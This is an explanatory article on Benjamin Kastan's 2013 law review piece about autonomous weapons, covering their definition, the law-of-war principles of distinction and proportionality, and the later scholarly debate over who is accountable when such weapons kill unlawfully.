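# Benjamin Kastan's "Autonomous Weapons Systems: A Coming Legal 'Singularity'?" (2013)

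## What the article argues and the law it applies

"Autonomous Weapons Systems: A Coming Legal 'Singularity'?" is a law review article by Benjamin Kastan, published in 2013 in the *University of Illinois Journal of Law, Technology and Policy*. It is about weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human decisions. Kastan asks whether armed forces could use such weapons within the law of war, and who would be responsible if one killed unlawfully. The law of war, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, binds everyone who fights in an armed conflict.

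Kastan argues that the technology of 2013 fell well short of what the law requires, so no one could lawfully deploy autonomous weapons yet, though better technology could change that. When a weapon went wrong, courts could hold people accountable much as they do for other weapons, once there was a settled "standard of care", the level of caution used to judge fault. Kastan considered a ban unnecessary because existing law already kept the weapons off the battlefield. This summary relies on quotations and page references in Rogers's *Legal Judgment Day for the Rise of the Machines*, a 2014 student note in the *Arizona Law Review*. Rogers, who chose the passages, disagreed with Kastan and wanted Congress to outlaw the weapons.

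Kastan wrote early in the debate over banning autonomous weapons. On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban before anyone had built the weapons. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, replied in February 2013 with *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. It argued that some of the report's legal analysis ignored where the technology was likely to go or made unfounded assumptions about the machines. By May 2014, delegates from more than eighty states were discussing the matter at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Kastan agrees with Human Rights Watch about what the machines could not yet do, but with Schmitt that this did not justify a ban.

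The "singularity" in the title is a term from futurism for a hypothetical moment when machines overtake human intelligence and begin to improve themselves, after which nobody can foresee what happens. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the idea popular, and the term also appears in the literature on autonomous weapons, for instance in the footnotes of *Double Elevation*. By adding "legal" and a question mark, Kastan seems to ask whether law faces a point past which its present rules no longer work, and his conclusions, as Rogers reports them, amount to a no.

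Kastan was cautious about the singularity in its literal sense, noting on page 50 that roboticists disagreed substantially about whether anyone would ever build highly intelligent machines. His legal argument does not depend on resolving this disagreement, because both of his questions arise as soon as a machine chooses a target, and even a fairly crude machine can do that.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

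Definitions of autonomous weapons usually start from Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, issued two days after the Human Rights Watch report. Thomas (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reproduces the directive's definition in full. It describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", where "engage" means attack. The definition also covers weapons that a human supervises and can override, as long as they can select and attack targets without that person's input.

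A remotely piloted drone such as the Predator, which the United States flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, falls outside the definition because a pilot on the ground controls it. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, illustrates the distinction with two drones. She classes a drone that suggests targets but cannot fire without its operator's approval as semi-autonomous, and one that can find and attack targets after launch without human involvement as autonomous. The classification does not depend on whether the aircraft flies itself.

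The landmine is a harder case, since it too kills without anyone choosing the particular victim. Crootof calls it automated rather than autonomous. Under her definition, an autonomous weapon acts on "conclusions derived from gathered information", within limits that people have programmed. A pressure mine draws no conclusions and goes off whether a soldier, a child or a cow steps on it. Crootof points out that without a requirement like this, the simplest mine and the scheming computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* would be equally autonomous.

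The boundary with semi-autonomous weapons is less clear. The Directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. This includes some missiles that find their target after launch, on the reasoning that the operator fires them where only the intended targets should come into the missile's view. Crootof objects that every autonomous weapon will work within limits that people set beforehand, so the distinction blurs. She quotes Mark Gubrud, a campaigner for robot arms control, who called this a loophole for highly autonomous weapons.

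Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on which of these definitions is used. Kastan wrote that the robotic systems then in service all kept a "human in the loop", someone who could veto the machine's decision. Human Rights Watch used that phrase only for weapons that strike on a human command, and described weapons that a human can merely override as having a human "on the loop". Under the Directive, a weapon that will fire unless somebody stops it is autonomous. So Kastan's statement can be true even if weapons that the Pentagon defines as autonomous were in service. Crootof argued that they were, and listed missiles held by Israel and Britain, as well as Chinese and Russian sea mines that determine when to release a torpedo.

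Reports of use in battle need the same care. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, writes that weapons with a fully autonomous mode had been used offensively in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and that both sides in Ukraine had them. But he adds that it is unclear whether anyone had switched that mode on in the Ukrainian and Russian drones, since a human normally supervises their missions. The capability is enough for Crootof, but it doesn't show whether a machine has chosen whom to kill.

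The Directive has changed little. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023, and the passage that Heller quotes from it uses "operator" where the older one used "human". International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the Directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, favoured tightening the existing terms. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a larger change. It would treat the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, whatever aircraft or missile carries out the strike.

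### Why armed forces want them

Kastan described militaries already working on such weapons and thought their most important advantage would be speed, if they could "successfully compress the targeting process". In that process, a person or machine notices an object, identifies it, decides whether to attack and then fires. Military writers call this cycle the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act, and the side that completes it faster has the advantage. People are the slow part of the loop, and Schmitt and Thurnher, in their 2013 article *Out of the Loop*, expected combat to become so fast that human operators might be unable to keep up.

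The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry, shoots at incoming missiles. A crew that stopped to discuss each missile would respond too late. Heller gives the Phalanx as an example of an autonomous weapon with a long record of defensive use. Kastan and the others had in mind the same speed in attack, against targets much harder to recognise than an incoming missile.

Human Rights Watch, which opposes the weapons, noted that they also need fewer people, reduce the risk to a military's own soldiers and respond faster. Kastan also mentioned the hope that they would spare both friendly troops and civilians unnecessary suffering. Some of these benefits come with any unmanned weapon. Rogers observed that a remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger. Autonomy mainly adds speed and the ability to keep operating when the enemy has jammed the radio link, a situation that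 *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) singles out as a special problem for military systems.

In 2012, before Kastan's article appeared, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists reported. The Directive of that November was more cautious. It addressed the risk of "unintended engagements", in which a failure leads a weapon to harm people or objects that its operators never meant to attack, and listed jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations among the causes. Rogers thought the military case for autonomous weapons was weaker than its supporters believed, because insurgents could learn a machine's blind spots and exploit them repeatedly, and hackers might turn it on its owners.

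Demand for autonomous weapons has not fallen. US defense secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it two months later, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The law of war

The rules that Kastan applied come from treaties and custom. A treaty binds the states that join it. The main treaties here are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977, which details the rules on attacks. Custom is what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Custom matters because the United States, the leading developer of these weapons, never ratified Additional Protocol I but accepts the basic rules on protecting civilians as custom.

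Kastan measures autonomous weapons against four principles (p. 58). One is military necessity, which means that force must serve a legitimate military purpose. Troops may blow up a bridge that carries the enemy's ammunition trucks, but they may not burn down an empty farmhouse because they are angry about a lost comrade. Military necessity does not permit troops to break the other rules, even when doing so would be useful.

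Distinction, which Kastan calls discrimination, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. A gunner may fire on a column of tanks but not on the bus of commuters behind it. The duty is harder to apply when civilians join the fighting, because they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in it. A farmer who is a lawful target while shooting at a patrol may be protected when he carries the same rifle to guard his sheep.

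An attack that passes that test can still violate proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. If a sniper is firing from the roof of an apartment block with forty families inside, the sniper is a lawful target, but a bomb that brought down the whole building would almost certainly break the rule. Because the rule concerns expected harm and anticipated advantage, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee at the time, and a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

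Humanity, the last of the four principles, protects soldiers as well as civilians by prohibiting suffering that no military purpose requires. The standard example is weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect. These fragments make surgery harder but do not disable the victim any sooner than metal ones would.

*Law at the Speed of AI* lists a duty to take feasible precautions before each attack, alongside distinction and proportionality. For example, a commander might strike a depot at night, when the street outside is empty. The same work also describes American policy, which is separate from these legal duties and requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". That phrase is open to interpretation, and it does not require a person to approve every shot.

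Before a new weapon reaches the troops, military lawyers are supposed to check whether its normal and expected use would break the state's legal obligations. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this check, called a weapons review, though many of the states it binds have no regular procedure. The United States reviews its weapons under the Pentagon's own rules. Kastan relied on this step, noting on page 56 that military lawyers already examine all new weapons systems for compliance with national and international law.

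Such a review can answer only part of the question. Schmitt complained that debates over new weapons, especially armed drones, kept confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful even if they kill only enemy soldiers, whereas a soldier who shoots a civilian with a rifle is misusing a lawful weapon. An autonomous weapon that could never be reliably aimed at lawful targets would be unlawful in itself, and a reviewer should reject it. One that worked well against warships at sea but badly in a crowded town would be more like the rifle, and the legality of using it would depend on where a commander sent it.

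Kastan's article is about what militaries may legally deploy. He accepts that a commander might lawfully use even a machine that can't tell soldiers from civilians, if nobody could reasonably expect to find a civilian on the battlefield.

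## Whether an autonomous weapon can obey distinction and proportionality

Kastan writes that technology would have to progress before autonomous weapons could satisfy the four principles (p. 58), and distinction worries him most. He calls the inability to tell combatants from civilians "perhaps the greatest hurdle" to lawful use (p. 59, quoted in Rogers). He observes that people find this hard too, and that their mistakes have been fatal (p. 60). The law allows an army to send soldiers into battle even though some of them will misidentify someone, so the occasional error cannot by itself make a machine unlawful. A machine that made fewer errors might even bring the reduction in suffering that Kastan mentions (p. 62).

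Rogers quotes nothing from Kastan on proportionality except its inclusion in the list of four principles. Rogers's account of Kastan's position therefore leaves open how accurate a machine would have to be, and whether better target recognition would help it judge proportionality.

Human Rights Watch doubted that progress would solve either problem. The armies likely to field autonomous weapons first had mostly been fighting insurgents, who wear no uniforms, so soldiers identify them by their conduct. A machine's sensors might miss a hidden weapon. The organisation argued that even a machine with perfect sensors could not judge a person's intentions, because that often depends on understanding the person's emotions, and a machine has no emotions of its own to draw on. In its example, two children are playing with toy guns close to a soldier, and their frightened mother comes running and shouts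 at them to stop. A soldier could recognise that the mother is afraid and the children are playing, but an autonomous weapon might detect only someone running towards it and two people with guns.

Roboticists had already proposed ways to build the law into the machine. The best known was the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a program that would check each attack in two steps before the weapon could fire. It would first run a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the target was a combatant and whether the weapon's orders required the attack. If the attack passed, an algorithm would weigh the likely civilian harm against the military value of the target. Human Rights Watch replied that the yes-or-no tests are easy to apply only when combatants carry visible marks. Arkin himself thought it too early to know whether the governor would work.

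### The same machine in a crowd and in a desert

The proportion of civilians in an area greatly affects how many of the people an autonomous weapon targets are civilians, as an invented example shows. Suppose the weapon monitors a district of 1,000 people, 10 of them combatants, and its software classifies the members of each group correctly 95% of the time. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 combatants and wrongly flags 49.5 of the 990 civilians as combatants. If it fired at everyone it flagged, it would kill roughly five civilians for every combatant.

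This happens even when the software works as designed. Civilians outnumber combatants by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate among civilians produces more false alarms than there are combatants. To reduce the civilian share of the flagged group to about one in ten, the software would have to identify civilians correctly about 99.9% of the time. A second sensor with the same 95% accuracy would also help if its errors were independent of the first's. If the weapon fired only when both sensors agreed, it would flag about 9 combatants and 2 or 3 civilians. But the second sensor would not protect a civilian holding a broom that both sensors mistake for a rifle.

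If the weapon is used with the same software in a stretch of desert that contains only the 10 combatants, it will still miss a combatant now and then, but it can't flag a civilian because there are none.

Schmitt and Thurnher built their reply to Human Rights Watch on this difference. They argued that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it would put civilians at excessive risk wherever an army used it. They compared autonomous weapons with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit a particular military target inside a city, so firing it at cities was illegal, but Iraq could lawfully fire it at troops in the open desert. In the same way, an army could lawfully send a weapon that cannot recognise civilians against a tank formation in remote desert, and a navy could use one from warships on the high seas, far from shipping lanes.

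Schmitt and Thurnher attached conditions to using an autonomous weapon in an area empty of civilians. The army must be able to confine the weapon to that area, through either its limited range or its programming, and arguably to limit how long it operates, since few places stay empty of civilians forever. A weapon meant for use against people in cities is unlawful in itself if it can't tell civilians from combatants. That is a substantial concession to Human Rights Watch, whose examples come mostly from populated places. Schmitt and Thurnher refute the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply, but showing that one could be used lawfully in the desert doesn't address the danger to civilians in cases like that of the mother and her children.

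For places where civilians are present, they relied partly on the point Kastan makes on page 60. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was diving to attack. In 1994 American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq after flying close to look at them and mistaking them for Iraqi ones. These cases show that people under stress can misread or override good information. They are weaker evidence that a machine could replace those people, because measuring an aircraft's altitude is much simpler than working out what someone on a street is about to do.

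The law also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher read this as forbidding an attack only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. They imagined software that would score the probability that a person was a combatant. A small body would suggest a child and lower the score, while a weapon in the person's hands would raise it. The machine would hold its fire if the score was below a threshold that people had set to suit the battlefield. Schmitt and Thurnher called these examples overly simple, and the children with toy guns show why, since their size would lower the score while their apparent weapons would raise it.

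*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, proposes a more cautious rule for wars in which fighters and civilians look alike. The weapon would treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that a person was taking part in the fighting. It would therefore miss some lawful targets, such as a lookout or someone directing mortar fire by mobile phone. Whether it would spare the children with toy guns depends on what counts as evidence. The toys would never set it off if it had to wait for a shot, but they might if pointing a gun at a soldier were enough.

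### Why proportionality is harder

Recognition software can be right or wrong about whether someone is wearing an enemy uniform, but proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and the law doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage justifies. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a strike on an enemy command post that the attacker expects to kill five civilians. Destroying the post might bring a large advantage early in a war. When the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat, it brings much less, so the same five deaths may be excessive, even though a weapon over the building could have the same sensor readings in both cases.

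Software can estimate the expected harm to civilians, which is one half of the proportionality comparison. Armed forces already make this estimate with a procedure called the collateral damage estimate methodology, which takes into account the weapon's precision and blast, the materials of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside them. Since these inputs are objective data, Schmitt and Thurnher saw no reason why a machine could not run the procedure. But the procedure only determines how senior an officer must approve the attack. That officer still has to decide whether the military advantage justifies the expected deaths.

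For the other half, Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that people could set limits in advance. A commander might decide that during intense fighting, destroying an enemy tank would justify the death of at most one civilian, and program the weapon accordingly. More advanced software could raise the limit if it found many tanks together, or lower it if a tank was driving away from the front. If the situation no longer justified any civilian deaths, the commander would not launch a weapon whose limit was fixed. They thought it unlikely that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage on their own, so for now the proportionality decision would stay with the people who programmed and launched the weapons.

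Human Rights Watch described a case that would be hard to handle with such limits. An autonomous aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go and a school bus may turn into the street. The leader's importance also depends on rank and on the stage of the war. International courts ask what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, and Human Rights Watch argued that nobody could program a machine to reproduce that judgement. Jarna Petman, whom Heller quotes, objects to the fixed ratios themselves, such as three civilians for every tank, because so much depends on context.

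Heller accepts that machines will struggle with proportionality in some settings, but he doubts that soldiers do much better. A cruise missile can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, during which civilians may walk into the target area. He also expects autonomous weapons to be more accurate than artillery or high-altitude bombing, so fewer attacks would raise difficult questions of proportionality. That accuracy helps only if the weapon has chosen the right target, because it does not protect a civilian mistaken for a combatant.

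The crew that launches a cruise missile makes a judgement that may be out of date 15 minutes later. If an autonomous weapon searches for targets over several hours, its commander's judgement has to hold for all that time and over a much larger area. Limits set in advance are therefore easier to defend for a short mission against one kind of target than for a long patrol over a town.

### Perfect, as good as a soldier, or better than the alternative

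Schmitt and Thurnher rejected perfection as the test because the law has never required it of soldiers, only that they act reasonably. Heller's test in 2023 was whether a machine can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. He argued that critics overestimate how often the law requires soldiers or machines to infer what people are thinking. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target even while asleep. Surrender depends on outward acts, such as raising one's hands or waving a white flag, so someone who secretly wants to give up but keeps shooting remains a target. A civilian who delivers ammunition to the front line loses protection whatever their motive. Heller thought a machine could handle most such cases by recognising objects and behaviour.

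Heller applied the same reasoning to the toy guns. The first step is to tell whether the guns are real, which is a matter of recognising objects. If they look real, the mother's words are the best clue, and a machine might understand them when a foreign soldier would not. But Heller conceded that if the guns were convincing and the mother shouted nothing as clear as "play", a person would understand the scene better.

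Heller then changed the example to argue that critics compare real machines with an ideal soldier. In his new version, the soldier is a recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend killed. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. Psychological research on stress and bias suggests that this soldier may well shoot. A machine does not fear dying, so it could wait.

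His evidence for the machines was weaker. He cited a Chinese company, Malong Technologies, whose software sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, and a security product called PatScan that recognised certain types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Neither figure comes from a battlefield, where people hide and smoke obscures the view. Recognising a rifle also doesn't establish that its owner is a combatant, especially in a country where many civilians carry one. Even if software could tell combatants from civilians at these rates, they would be no better than the rate in the invented district, where most of the people flagged were civilians.

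Two replies in 2025 questioned the comparison between humans and machines. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, pointed out that there are no clear statistics on how often people make targeting errors, so there is nothing to measure a machine against. States also don't agree on what error rate would make a weapon indiscriminate. An accuracy rate comes from a particular set of test data, and the weapon may perform differently in a new war. Software that is good at identifying lawful targets may still often mistake civilians for targets, so developers have to test for both.

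Bo also objected that armies mostly use people and software together, which makes it hard to tell human errors from machine errors. Her example is Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people as targets. A source told the magazine *+972* that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was male. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since a person approves each strike, but it shows that requiring human approval does not guarantee the careful human judgement that Human Rights Watch wanted to preserve.

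Schwarz and Renic (2025) argued in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that if Heller wants critics to accept soldiers as they are, he must also accept autonomous weapons as they are, with training data that is often incomplete, artificial or unsuitable. They expected such systems to be brittle, failing when conditions differ from those in training. They also rejected judging people and machines by one technical standard, because the law of war developed around human beings and their failings.

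Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, conceded some of this, agreeing that nobody knows how fast the technology will improve and that states should not rely on manufacturers' promises. But he replied that soldiers have biases too and that no exercise can prepare them for a real fear of death. He also made his test more specific, saying that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state shows that the weapon complies with the law there at least as well as soldiers would. He thought machines might soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities this might take decades or never happen.

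Placing the burden of proof on the state makes Bo's objection about missing statistics more important than Heller allows. Heller points to laboratory studies of decision-making and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot, but neither measures how often soldiers in a particular kind of battle mistake civilians for combatants. Without that figure, a state would find it hard to prove that its weapon does at least as well as soldiers, and under Heller's own rule it should then not use the weapon. The missing figure hardly matters for missile defence, where there are few civilians to misidentify, but it could keep autonomous weapons out of cities for a long time, even if they were better than soldiers.

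The law also requires attackers to choose the means likely to cause the least civilian harm, as long as they lose no military advantage by doing so. Schmitt and Thurnher concluded that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one is readily available, would cause less civilian harm and would do the job as well without significant risk to its operator. This rule can be stricter than Heller's test, since a machine might match an ordinary soldier and still cause more civilian harm than a remotely piloted drone. It can also be more lenient, because sometimes the only alternative is a large bomb, and a machine that does worse than a soldier might still harm fewer civilians than the bomb would.

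*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives an example of the lenient kind. An enemy headquarters in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker has a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, and a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone would kill all the soldiers, whom it recognises by their uniforms, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians as well. According to the article, choosing the bomb would be illegal because the drone would kill fewer civilians.

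The article argues that a machine can't attack anyone in the legal sense. The machine only carries out a process, and the person who launches the drone is attacking the headquarters, just like the person who drops the bomb. This is the article's answer to the objection that the drone would shoot civilians deliberately, whereas the bomb would kill them incidentally.

This answer is not entirely convincing. The bomb destroys a lawful target and kills the civilians because they are inside it, whereas the drone leaves the building standing and picks out people one by one. If a commander ordered soldiers to shoot anyone holding a long stick, few lawyers would call the cleaners' deaths incidental. Schmitt and Thurnher's rule on doubt supports this objection, since a reasonable soldier who knew he could not tell a mop from a rifle would hesitate before firing. The conclusion also depends on the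 attacker having only these two weapons. If a remotely piloted drone could enter the building and its operator could recognise a mop, the duty to choose the less harmful means would rule out both the autonomous drone and the bomb.

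## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully

Kastan wrote that autonomous weapons are "complex new systems" and "will fail at one point or another" (p. 65, quoted in Rogers). He still thought there could be as much accountability for them as for other weapons once the law had a "standard of care" for them (p. 48).

When a driver hits a cyclist, a court applies a standard of care by asking whether a careful driver would have braked sooner, even if the driver meant no harm. For an autonomous weapon, a court might ask whether a careful developer would have tested it in fog, or whether a careful commander would have checked the ferry timetable before launching it. Rogers reports Kastan's conclusion but not how much care the standard would require, whether it would bind commanders, programmers or manufacturers, or who would set it. The claim therefore has to be judged by what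 any such standard could achieve.

Human Rights Watch was much more pessimistic in 2012. It considered each person a court might blame and found reasons why each would probably escape liability. When a weapon does something that looks like a war crime but no person is liable for it, the problem is usually called the accountability gap. Critics feared, as Rogers put it, that little would then deter armed forces from using the weapons recklessly.

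### The cruise ship

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagined a marine weapon that carries torpedoes, patrols a preset region and attacks anything it identifies as an enemy warship. It sinks a cruise ship, killing everyone aboard. If somebody programmed it to do that, or sent it into a busy shipping lane knowing that it could not tell a cruise ship from a warship, prosecutors would have a fairly ordinary war crimes case. Crootof was interested in what happens when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She expected such accidents sooner or later, because even the designers of a complex program can't predict, or test in advance, how it will behave in every situation.

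A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful result. Suppose an officer launches an autonomous weapon into a strait and it sinks a passenger liner. He acted with intent if he wanted it to sink the liner, and with knowledge if he was aware that it would do so in the ordinary course of events. He was reckless if he had read that the weapon mistook a liner for a warship in trials, accepted that this might happen again and launched it anyway. He was only negligent if he never read the trial report but a careful officer would have. If the weapon passed every trial and the liner was far off its published route, he may have done nothing wrong.

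According to Crootof, courts have generally convicted people of war crimes only for intent or recklessness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a default rule of intent and knowledge, which seems even stricter. So an officer who was merely careless would escape conviction, just as a blameless one would.

This requirement is the main obstacle because it protects everyone who worked on the weapon. A prosecutor might know who wrote each line of code and who ordered the launch, and still have no crime to charge. When a crew fires an ordinary torpedo at a particular ship, a court can ask what they believed about it. The last human decision with Crootof's weapon was to patrol a region, so nobody had any belief about the liner for a court to examine.

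### Who might answer for it

To convict the commander directly, a prosecutor must prove that he ordered the unlawful attack, or that he saw that civilian deaths were reasonably likely and went ahead. But his order was to sink warships. Unless the weapon had a record of similar mistakes, it would be hard to show that he foresaw this one.

A commander could also be prosecuted under the doctrine of command responsibility. The prosecutor must show that a subordinate committed a crime, and that the commander had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. Crootof argues that these elements fit a machine badly. A machine has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime for which the commander would be responsible. Nobody can punish it, and if it reacts faster than a person can, even a commander who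 is watching may be unable to call off the attack.

Proving that the commander had reason to know is also difficult. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. In Crootof's view, a general awareness that complex machines are unpredictable does not meet that test, since commanders also know that soldiers sometimes commit crimes. She quotes *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch that asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or every robot with the same programming. The second answer seems right, because copies of a program share its flaws. A commander who launched an identical weapon a week after the liner sank would be taking a known risk, and a court could reasonably call that reckless. The gap in responsibility is therefore widest for the first accident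 of each kind, and armed forces could narrow it by recording failures and telling commanders about them.

A programmer is guilty if he deliberately wrote software to attack passenger ships. An honest bug would not be a crime, even if a court could identify who wrote it. Finding that person may be difficult, since a large team may have written the code without any member understanding all of it. Human Rights Watch treated this difficulty as a further barrier, but Crootof gave it less weight because courts regularly work out who did what.

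The manufacturer is even harder to hold responsible. International criminal tribunals generally try only people, so the company itself could not be tried, and its executives would be guilty only if they had wilfully contributed to the crime. Rogers considers liability unlikely because arms makers have traditionally had none under the law of armed conflict, citing page 74 of Kastan's article on this point.

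According to Rogers, Kastan argued on page 51 that proposals to punish the machine itself could prove more feasible and persuasive than many analysts expected. Crootof saw little sense in punishing robots for now, because the usual reasons for punishment, such as deterrence and rehabilitation, do not carry over well to them. Scrapping the weapon would remove a danger, but the passengers' families would hardly feel that anyone had been held responsible for the deaths.

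That leaves the state, which owes full reparation if a claimant shows that the weapon's act counts as the state's own and that it broke an international obligation. Crootof considers the first point simple, since the act belongs to the state that fields the weapon whether one compares the weapon to a rifle or a soldier. The second is harder to show than she suggests, because the rules on attacks depend on what the attacker could reasonably foresee. A navy that had tested the weapon thoroughly and checked the shipping schedules could argue that the sinking was a tragic mistake and broke no rule.

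The claimant also needs a court with jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if both states consent, and in April 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in general, not including the United States, China, Russia and France. When Iran sued over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, the United States contested the court's jurisdiction, then agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault.

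### Whether the gap is new

Heller thinks critics exaggerate the problem. According to Bo, he argues that a soldier who kills civilians by accident commits no war crime either, so the gap in responsibility matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist" with human soldiers. The *Vincennes* case supports his argument. The ship's crew killed 290 people, and the United States never publicly punished anyone on board or elsewhere in the navy.

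Bo agrees that a gap already exists, but she does not think it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can clearly compare the gap in human warfare with the one that machines create, because human and machine errors are hard to separate. A badly labelled training image and a hurried operator may both contribute to the same mistake. Bo therefore wants the law to address the errors of the whole system, including decisions that programmers made long before the attack.

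Heller is right about pure accidents. But an inquiry into a human mistake sometimes finds recklessness, such as a gunner who fired without looking. If a machine takes over the gunner's decision, any recklessness occurs earlier, in testing or procurement, and many people may share it. Autonomous weapons could then kill fewer civilians, but with a smaller share of those deaths leading to convictions. Heller's comparison needs to include both effects. With Bo's approach, investigators would at least look at the earlier decisions.

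### Making the state pay

Tort law, under which people sue for injuries, does not require a guilty mind, and "standard of care" is one of its ordinary terms. Crootof complained in a footnote that the few writers on autonomous weapons who discussed tort law, such as Kastan and Human Rights Watch, dealt only with practical obstacles in domestic, usually American, law.

Those obstacles are serious. Families of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the American government and the companies that had built the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims, reasoning that armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to people they direct force against in authorised wartime action. Foreigners can also try to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, which covers certain violations of international law, but the Supreme Court presumes that it does not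 cover wrongs committed abroad unless they are closely enough connected with the United States.

Crootof would move the claim into international law and bring it against the state. She uses the term "war torts" for serious violations of the law of war for which a state is responsible, and the same act can also be a war crime. For autonomous weapons she proposes strict liability, so the state would pay for the injury even if everyone had been careful, though it could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

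She argues against relying on a standard of care because an armed force can meet the standard and keep causing harm. Suppose a carefully tested weapon still sinks one civilian ship in every 1,000 patrols. A navy that runs 1,000 patrols a year will sink about one ship and owe nothing, because it was not negligent. If it doubles the patrols, it will sink about two and still owe nothing, even if the extra patrols achieve little. Under strict liability it would pay for both ships, which would give it a reason to cancel patrols that are not worth the risk. Victims' families would also not have to prove which test somebody should have run, which is nearly impossible when the records are secret.

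States might accept liability for war torts more readily than one would expect. Crootof notes that the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. It also offered to compensate the victims' families soon after the attack by the *Vincennes*. She infers that governments object less to paying than to accepting moral blame, and that they would pay more readily if war torts were clearly separated from war crimes.

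Voluntary payments let a government choose when to pay and how much. Crootof's scheme would take away that choice, ideally through a treaty and a special tribunal in which independent lawyers could sue on the victims' behalf. The states that use the weapons would have to agree. Compensation might also do little to deter a rich military, and it would not satisfy anyone who thinks an individual should face punishment.

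### Treating software as a subordinate or an accomplice

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want to keep individuals criminally liable. They write about programs that recommend targets, such as Lavender, rather than autonomous weapons. They reject strict liability because serious crimes have traditionally required moral fault, and because adopting it would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute. Reopening the treaties could also give governments a chance to weaken existing protections.

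Scharf and Bazzy argue against strict criminal liability, under which a person could go to prison without being at fault. *A Taste of Armageddon*, a 2025 article by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, argued that taking part in an AI-assisted military system should be enough for guilt. It relied on a doctrine that makes members of a criminal group answer for one another's foreseeable crimes. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires foreseeability, and that the International Criminal Court has never applied it. Their point about moral fault does not apply to Crootof's proposal, which would only make states pay, but their doubts about new treaties do.

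Instead of strict liability, Scharf and Bazzy ask judges to adapt two existing doctrines. The first is command responsibility, which would treat the software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to ensure the software was properly designed and tested, watch it in use and step in when it went wrong. They would be liable if they should have known about violations. Scharf and Bazzy would extend this duty to developers and procurement officers, who in their view exercise a kind of command over the system.

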